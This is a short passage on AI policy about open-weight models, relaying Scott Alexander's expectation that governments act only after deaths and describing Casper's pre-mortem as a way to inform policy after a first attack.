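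In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander expects governments to act only after people have died. The 50-death threshold is low enough that the first major event might serve as the warning, as long as the first attack isn't also the worst. Casper wants the pre-mortem to help in that situation too, by better informing governments' discussion after a first attack so that they can prevent a second or third.
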